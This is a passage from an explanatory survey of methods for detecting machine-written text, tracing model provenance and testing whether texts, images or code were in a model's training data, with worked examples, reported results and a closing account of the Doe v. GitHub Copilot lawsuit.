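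Replacing some words with synonyms can make machine text harder to detect than paraphrasing all of it. Radvand and colleagues tested about six million texts using a small stand-in model, because they had no access to the models that wrote them. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected 82.5% of unedited machine texts, 74% of paraphrased ones and 49% of those with synonym replacements. These figures measure only whether the test can tell that some language model wrote a text, because a stand-in cannot identify which one.

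A stand-in model's raw likelihoods also shift with the subject and length of the text. To avoid this, *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses the order in which predictable and surprising words appear. Language models tend to follow a surprising word with a very predictable one more often than people do.

If two sources give almost the same probability to every text, no test can flag one source's texts much more often than the other's. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, study how someone could deliberately create this situation by repeatedly rewriting machine text towards samples of a person's writing. They prove that each attempted rewrite shrinks the remaining difference from the person's writing by at least a constant factor. The proof assumes that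 every sentence has a fixed list of acceptable phrasings and, in its main version, that one number describes how human writing differs from the scoring model's preferences. Real writing is unlikely to be that simple, so the proof shows how detection could fail in principle, but not that today's paraphrasing tools make it fail.

Small differences add up over many independent texts from one source, so a hundred posts from an account can be informative even if a single post is not. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to code, using batches of about 1,000 samples.

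### Close relatives

Models from one family are much harder to tell apart than models from different companies. Modarres and colleagues' classifier, choosing between two Llama models at a time, was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Distilled models were often easier to separate from their teachers, with 75% accuracy for a small model distilled from Llama 3.1 8B and over 99% for one distilled from a Mistral model.

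They also adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to mathematics problems with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights, and applied the correction at strengths from 5% to 100%. The stronger the correction, the easier it was to distinguish the adapted model from its base. But the classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing most pairs of Llama versions with neighbouring strengths. An accused developer may therefore face a text that can be traced to a base model thousands of people have adapted, but not to any one person's copy.

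### Tracing a derivative through the training order

A developer who trained the base model has evidence that outsiders lack, the order in which the model saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Alice releases an open model and suspects that Bob's social media bot runs on a derivative of it. Language models retain traces of their training data, like a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the older writing still shows through. Later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so Alice can test whether Bob's text is correlated with the order of her training data.

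This controls false positives unusually well. If Alice shuffled her data at random, the order is unrelated to topic, style or quality, so another model trained on the same documents in a different order correlates with hers only by chance. To get a p-value, she can compare the real order with random reshufflings. If the real order fits Bob's text better than all of 999 reshufflings do, the p-value is 0.001, meaning that a link at least that strong would appear once in 1,000 cases if Bob's text had no connection with her training run.

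Alice doesn't need Bob's prompts, and there are two ways for her to test his text:

- She can count how often eight-token sequences from Bob's text occur in each batch of her training data, and check whether the matches become more frequent in later batches. This needs no new training but a great deal of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, but their results for Pythia 6.9B are less favourable. The median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million.
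- She can repeat the last few percent of her training run several times with the data in a different order, and check whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under the retrained copies.

The score for the second method is

$$z = \frac{L_0 - \bar L}{s},$$

where *L*₀ is the log-likelihood of Bob's text under Alice's model, and *L̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of its log-likelihoods under the copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. For OLMo 2 7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing versions whose last training phase had the same data in different orders. With 640 tokens, about a page, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave more than 0.06.

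The OLMo figures call for caution because they use only two copies for comparison. An exact test with two copies can't give a p-value below one in three. The smaller p-values reported depend on assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, whose width is hard to estimate from two numbers. A developer who wanted to accuse someone on this basis would need many more copies, and each one means repeating part of an expensive training run.

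Fine-tuning also weakens the second method. In the experiments with tiny models, the method lost power once Bob had trained on 1% as many documents as Alice used in her original run, even with 32,000 tokens of his text.

The evidence is much stronger if Alice can query Bob's model and get probabilities for her own training examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this on about 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, using 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and five million for OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three Pythia versions that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so Bob would have weakened his model by disguising it this way.

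A low p-value shows that Bob's text depends on Alice's training run in some way. He may be running her model or a fine-tuned copy of it, or he may have trained a separate model on its output. Only someone who knows the training order can run the test, so an outside expert would need Alice to disclose at least part of it.

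## Whether the output was in the training data

Alice's test looks for traces of a whole training run, but a songwriter who sues a developer usually wants to know whether the model was trained on one particular lyric. Membership inference tests whether a given item was in the training data. The idea comes from genetics, where researchers in 2008 tested whether one person's DNA was part of a pooled sample. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to classifiers they built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

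Whether a text was in the training data is a separate question from whether the model can produce it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a model with 140 million parameters on about seven million web texts and ran one of the strongest membership tests on it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, but the model would hardly ever reproduce any of them. Even for the easiest one, a user would have to enter the first 50 tokens about 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of seeing the next 50. Conversely, most of what a chatbot writes in ordinary use was never in its training data.

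### Tests based on the loss

Training adjusts the weights to make the training texts more probable. The simplest membership test therefore computes a text's loss, which is the average surprise *S* from the previous section, and flags the text if the loss is below a threshold.

Some texts have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. One remedy is to divide the total loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a file compressor that shrinks repetitive text the most. Suppose a legal disclaimer from outside the training data has a total loss of 240 and compresses to 300 bytes, while a diary entry from the training data has a total loss of 600 and compresses to 1,000 bytes. The disclaimer has the lower raw loss, which wrongly suggests that it was in the training data. After division, the diary entry correctly has the lower score, 0.6 compared with 0.8 for the disclaimer.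 Another remedy, called Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens in the text.

Papers on membership tests have often reported AUROCs of about 0.8, but mostly on benchmarks that split texts by date. WikiMIA, for example, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give an example of each in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, an article about a hurricane that threatened Hawaii in 2014 and one about a film award announced in February 2023. Anyone can sort these correctly from the dates, without using the model. On several published benchmarks, simple classifiers with no access to the model did better than the best membership tests.

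In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues built a benchmark without this flaw from the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. They matched training texts and unseen texts in vocabulary and length, and in quality and date where they could. They also discarded unseen texts that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. A classifier that saw only the words of a text then had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. Of 18 membership tests, two tied for the best average AUROC, 0.68, and one of them was the simple zlib test. The zlib test did best on data from the middle stage of training (0.78), largely because that stage contained curated mathematics problems, which are unusually easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42.

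Sun and Cai report much higher averages, between 0.91 and 0.98, for their regression on token probabilities, but an outsider rarely has the labelled examples needed to train it. The tests in *OLMo-Detect* that were trained on labelled examples also lost accuracy on kinds of text not included in those examples.

### A test that needs only the model's answers

The loss is unavailable for most commercial chatbots. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use sampled answers instead:

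1. Give the model the first half of the document and ask it to continue.
2. Collect 50 to 100 continuations.
3. Measure how much of the real second half appears in each continuation.
4. Combine the scores, for example by taking the highest, and compare the result with a threshold.

For a continuation *o* and a real second half *y*, the coverage is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_L(o, y) = \frac{\text{tokens of } y \text{ inside a run of at least } L \text{ tokens that also appears in } o}{\text{tokens of } y}.$$

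If *y* has ten tokens and *o* contains one run of four of them and another run of three, the coverage is 0.7 for *L* = 3 and 0.4 for *L* = 4.

Hallinan and colleagues tested this on a date-split benchmark and on a harder one they made from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and test | Split by date | Two versions of the same article |
|---|---|---|
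| GPT-4, coverage | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, coverage | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Llama 1 65B, coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 1 65B, loss | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Most of the apparent success on GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappears when the topics match. The harder benchmark may understate the test's accuracy, though, because it assumes that the models trained on the version from the end of 2016, and GPT-4 may have trained on a later one. On public data used to fine-tune chatbots, coverage had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85.

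### Training reference models

Weak results could mean either that the tests are poor or that training on a text leaves little trace. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) is a much stronger test and helps to separate the two explanations. It compares the model with others that did and did not train on the text:

1. Train many reference models of the same design on random subsets of a large pool, so that about half of them train on the text in question.
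2. Record each reference model's loss on the text. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. Compute the loss *ℓ* of the model under test and divide the height of the first curve at *ℓ* by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}.$$

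Suppose a model's loss on the text averages 2.0 if it was trained on the text and 2.2 if it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. A loss of 2.05 then gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favour of the text having been in the training data. If chance differences between training runs raise both standard deviations to 0.5, the same loss gives a ratio of 1.04, which is almost no evidence.

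According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), a reliable estimate usually takes dozens of reference models. RMIA, a variant that also compares the item with many others, needs far fewer reference models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to one billion parameters, and typically used 128 to test each target. When a model went through its training data once, as is common for large language models, LiRA's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70. It rose to 0.80 for a model that went through the data ten times. Half the texts in the pool were not in the training data, and neither were 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts. Many individual verdicts also changed when the training run had a different random seed.

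*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that for models that do not overfit, nearly all the items LiRA flags are training data, but this share falls substantially when training items are rare among those tested.

### A coin flip for each document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest measurement on a language model. The Allen Institute for AI had published everything needed to repeat the last 50 billion tokens of training for its model OLMo 2 1B. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced a small part of it with their own documents. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched in source, length and difficulty. They used the institute's original model, trained without the inserted documents,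 as the comparison.

The main results concern 4,832 pairs of previously unseen texts, with one text in each pair inserted once into the training data and the other held out. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its held-out partner. But other arXiv papers that the model never saw also became about 4% more probable per token, because it had trained on more arXiv papers. A tester who saw only that a paper had become more probable could easily mistake this general improvement for evidence that the paper was in the training data.

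Even with the institute's run for comparison, the test had an AUROC of 0.77 and caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. If 1,000 of 10,000 tested documents had been in the training data, the test would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 90. Using a better score and a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 31%. Tests without a reference model performed close to chance.

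Documents repeated in the training data are much easier to detect. At a 1% false positive rate, the test began to catch most inserted arXiv papers between four and eight copies. After the model was fine-tuned into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained. These figures come from one small model, and Banaei and colleagues started every inserted document at the beginning of a training window, which makes detection easier.

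### Comparing an image with and without its caption

Image generators often train both with and without a caption or class label, so a tester can ask how much the label helps the model predict an image. For a model *M*, an image *x* and a label or caption *c*, the score is

$$\Delta(M, x, c) = \log P_M(x \mid c) - \log P_M(x).$$

The score is the log-probability of an image *x* given its label *c* minus its log-probability without the label, or log *P*(*x* | *c*) − log *P*(*x*). If a photograph of a bicycle has a log-probability of −5,000 with the label "bicycle" and −5,040 without it, the score is 40. The score tends to be larger if the model was trained on the image with its label. By Bayes' rule, it also equals log *P*(*c* | *x*) − log *P*(*c*), the amount by which seeing the image raises the log-probability of the label.

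Autoregressive image models give these probabilities directly, token by token. Diffusion models don't, so testers add noise to the image and compare how accurately the model predicts that noise with and without the caption.

Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, measured how well the best of these tests separate training photographs from held-out ones. At a 1% false positive rate, a version called ICAS identified 99% of the training photographs for VAR, 73% for RAR and 17% for LlamaGen, three models trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on 2,500 photographs for 50,000 steps, a test called CLiD identified 36% of those photographs for version 1.4 and 32% for version 2.1. Each photograph went through training at least 20 times, so CLiD would probably identify fewer of the images in Stable Diffusion's original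 training data.

### Feeding the model its own output

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, study what happens when a model repeatedly regenerates an item. With a diffusion model, each step adds a fixed amount of noise to the image, and the model removes it. With a language model, each step generates some tokens at the end of a window of text and drops the same number from the front. This repeats until none of the original text remains. A training item tends to stay close to where it started, which they call anchoring, while an unseen item drifts towards other training data.

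One test used images with a large part blacked out. After repeated generation, the final picture was compared with the original and ten other images of the same class. With 60% of the image missing, the original was the closest match for 31% of training images and 7% of unseen ones, compared with 9% expected by chance.

Łapacz and Pawlak combine the trajectory measurements with the score of an older test. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

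| Model | Existing test | Alone | With repeated generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR (autoregressive images) | Min-K%++, a successor to Min-K% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| RAR (autoregressive images) | Strongest available | 44.4% | 47.3% |
| DiT-MoE-XL (diffusion) | Noise-prediction loss | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| DiT-MoE-XL (diffusion) | Strongest available | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B (text) | Strongest available | 18.4% | 24.3% |

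The gain is large for weak tests and modest for strong ones. Extra queries alone do not explain it, because the detection rate for Pythia fell from 18.4% to 10.2% when Łapacz and Pawlak used the same number of queries on separate altered copies of each text. Detection also varies widely by kind of text. The combined test caught about 75% of Pythia's training texts from a set of mathematics problems, but only 5% to 7% of those from the discussion site Hacker News. Łapacz and Pawlak needed known training items and known unseen items to fit the combined score, and they describe the result as statistical evidence rather than proof.

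### Training images and the model's own images

All the image experiments so far compared training images with photographs the model had never seen. Zhao and colleagues asked what happens when the disputed image may be the model's own output. A model tends to give high probabilities to both its training images and its own outputs, so a membership test can mistake an output for training data. Someone could generate a picture with RAR, run a membership test on it and wrongly accuse the developer of training on it.

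The table gives the share of training images that each method distinguished from images the model generated, at a 1% false positive rate. The middle column gives the best result from existing membership and attribution tests for each model.

| Model | Best existing test | Data Circuit Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| RAR | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| VAR | 61.9% | 99.3% |
| LlamaGen | 9.3% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
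| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.7% | 100% |

In some of these failures, the test ranks images in the wrong order. ICAS has an AUROC of 0.009 for RAR because RAR's own images almost always score higher than its training images. For VAR, the order is as expected and the AUROC is 0.97, so reversing the test would not work for every model.

The hardest case is an image that the model has memorised. Researchers extracted near-copies of training images from diffusion models in 2023 and from autoregressive image models in 2025. Zhao and colleagues used the 2025 method to find 169 ImageNet photographs that RAR-XXL, the largest RAR model, reproduces almost exactly, and tried to tell each photograph from the model's version of it. Three existing methods had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62, while Zhao's team's own method, Data Circuit Breaker, had 0.975. At a 5% false positive rate, Data Circuit Breaker caught 93.5%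 and the others caught at most 3%.

Data Circuit Breaker works in three stages:

1. It tests the image against the model's autoencoder. For diffusion models it uses AEDR's ratio of two round-trip errors, and for autoregressive models it multiplies that ratio by the distance to the nearest codebook entries. An image with a low score counts as generated.
2. It runs ICAS on the remaining images only, to separate training images from unseen ones. With the model's own images out of the way, the usual assumption that training images score highest holds again.
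3. If a newer model has trained on an older model's images, both may share an autoencoder, so the first stage can't separate their outputs. The method then computes the image's log-probability under each model, given its caption, and checks whether the pair of numbers looks more like fresh images from the older model or from the newer one.

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage. The second is an existing membership test and has the same weaknesses, so the method still identifies only 17% of LlamaGen's training photographs when the alternative is an unseen photograph. The third stage works better for autoregressive models than for diffusion models. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four models on 5,000 images from the originals, the third stage separated those images from the copy's own output in at least 99% of cases for VAR and RAR, but in 42% and 54% for the two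 versions of Stable Diffusion. LiRA and RMIA, with five reference models each, did worse than the three-stage method on average across all comparisons for VAR and RAR.

Suppose a photographer finds a near-copy of her photograph online and suspects that RAR generated it. If the method is run on both files and works correctly, it classifies her photograph as a training image and the near-copy as generated. But once the first stage has classified the near-copy as generated, the method does not test whether the picture it imitates was in the training data. The evidence for that is the near-copy's close resemblance to a photograph older than the model. A high membership score for the near-copy would add no evidence, since the model's outputs score high anyway.

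A file can also be both an output and a training item, if one model generated it and a developer then trained another model on it. An answer therefore has to specify the model for each claim. The order of the stages also leaves a gap, because a photograph passed through the model's autoencoder looks generated and so never reaches the membership test.

### Why a high score does not prove training

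Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove training for a commercial model, however good the test becomes. To accuse a developer, one has to show that the test would rarely flag the item if the model had not trained on it. For an item *x* and a test score *T*, the relevant false positive rate is

$$\Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \text{ is in the range that the test flags}\,\right],$$

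where *D*₀ is the developer's training data without *x*, and the probability is over the randomness of training the model *f*. Estimating this directly would mean training the model many times without *x*. An outsider knows neither the data nor the exact procedure, and even the developer would find it prohibitively expensive.

Testers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on other items that the model can't have seen and counting how many it flags. That rate can differ from the rate for the item in dispute. Suppose a test flags songs with a low loss. Without training on a certain song, half of all possible training runs would still give it a low loss by chance, while other unseen songs always get a high loss. A tester with 1,000 control songs would measure a false positive rate of zero, although the rate for the disputed song is 50%.

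Better controls help only in part. A tester can remove most of the difference in date by comparing texts from just before the model's training cutoff with texts from just after it. But this comparison doesn't test older texts, and the developer may have collected a given source long before the official cutoff or added newer data after it.

An author could also compare the published text with unpublished drafts that can't have been in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random, so the book could equally have been about Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the novels from its data and trains a model on the rest of the web. The model would still assign the text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because the book's publication led to reviews, fan pages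 and Wikipedia articles that mention Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that it trained on the book itself.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unseen items that closely resemble a training item. They imagine an auditor who presents such a test to a judge, and a company that discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar items. A songwriter whose chorus resembles an older song could face this defence, since the model may have been trained only on the older song.

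The objection is strongest when the gap between training items and unseen items is small, as it was for documents that appeared once in OLMo 2's training data. It matters much less for long verbatim passages. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence, with a false positive rate of roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a trillion such continuations, the rate is one in a billion, though nobody can count the continuations exactly.

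### Planted marks, random choices and whole collections

A publisher who plans ahead can avoid the problem by planting a canary, a random string with no meaning that only a web crawler is likely to read. For example, it adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it computes the model's loss on the real number and on many other numbers that it could equally have drawn. If the real number ranks among the *k* lowest losses in a set *X* of candidates, the false positive rate is at most

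$$\frac{k}{|X|}.$$

The proof is short. If the model did not train on the number, the publisher's random draw had no influence on the model. For any fixed model, at most *k* of the candidates can rank in the lowest *k*, so the chance of having drawn one of them is at most *k*/|*X*|. With 10,000 candidates and a real number in the lowest ten, that is 0.1%. Nobody has to retrain the model, and the result holds even for a model with odd preferences, since those preferences can't depend on the draw. (Alice's shuffled training order in the previous section is sound for the same reason.)

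Publishers can also watermark the text itself by slightly favouring words from a secret random list. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detects training on such text when the watermark covers as little as 5% of the training data, which is still far more than most publishers contribute. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a method of planting marks that detected training in 73.4% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model, at a 1% false positive rate and a 10% injection rate. A positive result is therefore about 73 times as likely if the model trained on the marked data as if it did not. These methods don't help people whose work was already online without a mark.

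For an unmarked text, only someone who can train models can supply the missing comparison. Banaei and colleagues' coin flips show what that involves, but the exact twin was possible only because the institute had published its data order. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good, and a competent outsider could train one if the developer has published the whole training recipe. For GPT-4 or Claude, only the developer could train such a model.

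Pooling many documents makes the evidence much stronger. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test needed 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection in 80% of cases at a 5% false positive rate, and 87 pairs when the only reference was the model's earlier published checkpoint. A music publisher with hundreds of songs can therefore get stronger evidence than a songwriter with one, but it still needs comparable songs that it knows were not in the training data. If it chose which songs to publish by quality rather than at random, the comparison is open to the same objection as one with unpublished drafts.

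A collection can also show a clear signal without revealing which of its documents the developer used. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that returns a list of suspected training items and limits the expected share of wrong ones. The guarantee assumes that the unseen items used for calibration come from the same distribution as the unseen items under test. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) requires the same, because differences in topic, date or source can shift the scores even when the model wasn't trained on the items. In its experiments, individual documents were easier to identify if the developer had used them in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot, possibly because training repeats those documents more often.

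## Tests on computer code

Membership tests on prose go wrong with texts that are predictable whether or not the model trained on them, such as legal disclaimers. This problem is much more common in computer code. A program has to follow the grammar of its language exactly, so a model can often predict the next bracket or keyword with near certainty. Programmers also share naming conventions and learn the same solutions to common problems, so two people or two models may independently write the same function.

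### Why a probable function need not be a copy

Insertion sort is a method that many programming courses teach. It takes each item of a list in turn and slides it to the left until it is in the right place. In the language Python it usually looks something like this:

```python
def insertion_sort(a):
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        key = a[i]
        j = i - 1
        while j >= 0 and a[j] > key:
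            a[j + 1] = a[j]
            j -= 1
        a[j + 1] = key
    return a
```

Suppose this function has 80 tokens. A model trained on a particular file containing it gives each token a probability of 97%, and a model that never saw that file gives each token 95%. The probability of the whole function is then 8.7% under the first model and 1.7% under the second. Both models will write it often, and the fivefold difference could easily come from one of them being slightly better at Python.

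A 300-token function that calculates late fees for a village library might have variables with names like `gumboot`, an unexplained extra charge of 37 pence on the ninth day, and the comment "Marta says never round this". A model that has memorised the function might give each token a probability of 97%, for a likelihood of about 0.0001. A model that has never seen it can predict the brackets and keywords but not the names or the comment. If it gives the tokens an average probability of 60%, the likelihood is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The likelihoods differ by a factor of more than 10⁶², which greater skill at Python can't plausibly explain.

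Someone can destroy much of the evidence in the library function in a few seconds, though, by running an automatic formatter, renaming the variables and deleting the comment. The function would still make the odd charge on the ninth day, but a tester who only compares text would probably miss it.

### How often models reproduce training code

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured reproduction while controlling for common idiom. They mainly studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from different stages of training. The reference model was a checkpoint from before a late training stage, and the target was one from after it. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the code used in that stage and had a language model discard those without meaningful logic,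 which left 5,000 functions for most datasets. They gave each checkpoint the opening line of a function and the code before it, up to 250 tokens, and had it complete the function by greedy decoding.

A completion counted as near-verbatim if its BLEU score was at least 0.75. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter target reached this threshold for 1.6% of functions and the reference model for 1.2%. The target alone reproduced only 0.5%, so a tester without the reference model would have reported about three times as much memorisation. The reference model's rate was as high as 4.3% for Rust functions. Across all the datasets, the target alone reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions.

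The 0.5% may be too low or too high. Some of the code had already appeared in earlier training, so the reference model may have memorised it too, which would make the figure too low. The target had also trained on a lot of other code in the meantime, so some of its extra matches may come from improved programming ability. The functions came from public code in general, and developers find it hard to filter out code with restrictive licences, so some of the reproduced functions presumably carried licence conditions.

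StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter code model from 2023, serves as a historical comparison. Its developers trained a base model on many programming languages, then gave it about two more passes through the Python files. For StarCoder and CrystalCoder, a smaller model trained partly on the same data, the target model alone reproduced between 0.4% and 0.8% of functions nearly verbatim. Rates for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 were up to 50% lower than for the 32-billion-parameter version.

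Duplication has a large effect on whether a model reproduces code. The Python functions that OLMo 3 reproduced nearly verbatim had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the same part of the training data, compared with 0.2 for other functions. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a study of Java code, used only pre-training samples that occurred more than three times in the training data, so its results are weak evidence about a file that appeared only once.

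*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) sorted the code statements that several models had memorised by type. Control flow (such as loops and conditions) made up 25.2%, testing code 23.5% and import statements 17.9%. Programmers tend to write all three in much the same way, so a model may have been able to predict much of this code without memorising it. The models also reproduced licence texts and some unique snippets, which are harder to explain that way.

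Current models can apparently recall much larger pieces. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked AI agents to build 186 programs from a specification. The original code for each program was already public, and the benchmark measured how many 12-token windows the new code shared with it. A single shared window is not evidence of recall, because even the C loop header `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {` has 15 tokens and so contains four of them. But three Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, had an overlap above 50% on 24 to 30 of the programs, and above 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models never exceeded 50%.

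All the models worked from the same specifications, so the specifications alone can't explain the overlap. Memory is the most likely explanation, although a comparison with repositories published after the models' training would be a stronger test. Recall did not reliably produce working programs. Fable 5 did no better on its high-overlap tasks than on the rest, and the other two models did 5 and 10 percentage points better on theirs.

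### Copies that behave the same but read differently

A text comparison fails when code is renamed or restructured, so Meeus and colleagues also compared what the functions do. An AI coding agent built a working environment for each training function, wrote ten varied inputs, and ran the original and the model's version on them. Two functions counted as equivalent if they behaved identically, including their errors and any files they wrote, on at least 80% of the inputs. The inputs had to cover at least 80% of the original's lines. The agent reached a conclusive result for about 90% of functions.

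In one case, the training function contained hard-coded values for certain cities. Given only the opening of the function, the target model wrote a completely restructured version with the same values. This version matched the original's behaviour on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. The target model's version had a BLEU score of 0.26, far below the near-verbatim threshold.

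With the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, 1.0% to 3.4% of functions were equivalent only in the target and had low text overlap. For StarCoder and CrystalCoder the range was 0.3% to 0.5%, perhaps partly because these older models write fewer working functions. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged for the larger OLMo 3. The behaviour test rejected 67% of the functions that text comparison flagged, often because the shared text was boilerplate or documentation.

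Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster test. The best one they tried was asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 68% of the equivalent functions, while text measures found 26% to 29%. But only about 2% of the functions tested were equivalent. Among 10,000 functions, the language model would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98, so a flagged function still needs the full test.

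Functions that the target reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates (code with similar meaning but different wording) in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. This makes a match in behaviour weaker evidence that the target learned from any one author. If 83 people have published similar logic, the target may have learned it from any of them, or from all of them together.

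### Membership tests for code

Most membership tests for code start from the same idea as those for prose, that training makes an item more probable. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) describes several that add signals specific to code:

- Gotcha combines the prompt, the model's completion and the true completion.
- Buzzer corrects for how difficult the code is to predict.
- CodeMI trains imitations of the target model, so that it can learn what membership looks like.
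- AdvPrompt-MIA varies the prompt in ways that should not matter to a programmer and learns from the model's reactions.

The same study evaluated CodeMI, AdvPrompt-MIA and general likelihood tests on functions in several languages, and then on altered copies. Altered copies make it unclear which answer is correct. Suppose the library function was in the training data and a tester holds a copy with every variable renamed. That exact file was never in the training data, so a negative result is formally correct, but the programmer who wrote the function would call it wrong. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether a copy still counts if its spacing, names or statements have changed, or if only its behaviour is the same.

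*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) treats membership tests as an attack on companies that train a code-completion tool on their own private code, because a successful test reveals that a particular snippet was in the training data.

*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes a different use, checking students' assignments. The detector uses the probabilities a model gives to the submitted code's tokens to classify the code as seen or unseen in training, on the assumption that seen code has lower perplexity. This is a poor basis for accusing a student, because a student who writes insertion sort unaided will also hand in highly predictable code. Even a correct "seen" result is evidence only that the code was in the model's training data. The student could have found the code in a textbook, and a chatbot could have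 written an assignment that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Which model wrote the code

Attribution studies look for patterns characteristic of particular models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained a classifier to identify the source of C programs. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) covers four models and four programming languages. Its method separates features specific to one model from those that code from any source would share. This is a sensible approach because the task dictates most of a program such as insertion sort, leaving few choices that could distinguish one model from another. The study found consistent differences between the models and reports reliable attribution.

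A classifier that has only four candidates and no way to abstain will attribute a fifth model's code to one of them. New model versions will probably cause problems too, as they did for the text classifier ATLAS. Code may well be harder to attribute than prose, because tools format it automatically and programmers edit it before they use it. A large batch of samples would help, but a dispute often concerns a single function.

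### Doe v. GitHub

Programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, a tool that completes code. Copilot was trained on public GitHub repositories, where many licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the copyright notice. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute, forbids removing or altering such information. The plaintiffs alleged that Copilot sometimes produced "identical copies of code Copilot was trained on" without the notices. They also gave examples of it reproducing their own code "essentially verbatim".

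The dispute was about how exact a copy must be. According to the law firm Skadden's commentary *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), Judge Jon Tigar held that the section covers only identical copies. The plaintiffs had acknowledged that Copilot's output was more often a modified copy than a verbatim one. In June 2024 he dismissed the claim again, finding that they had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

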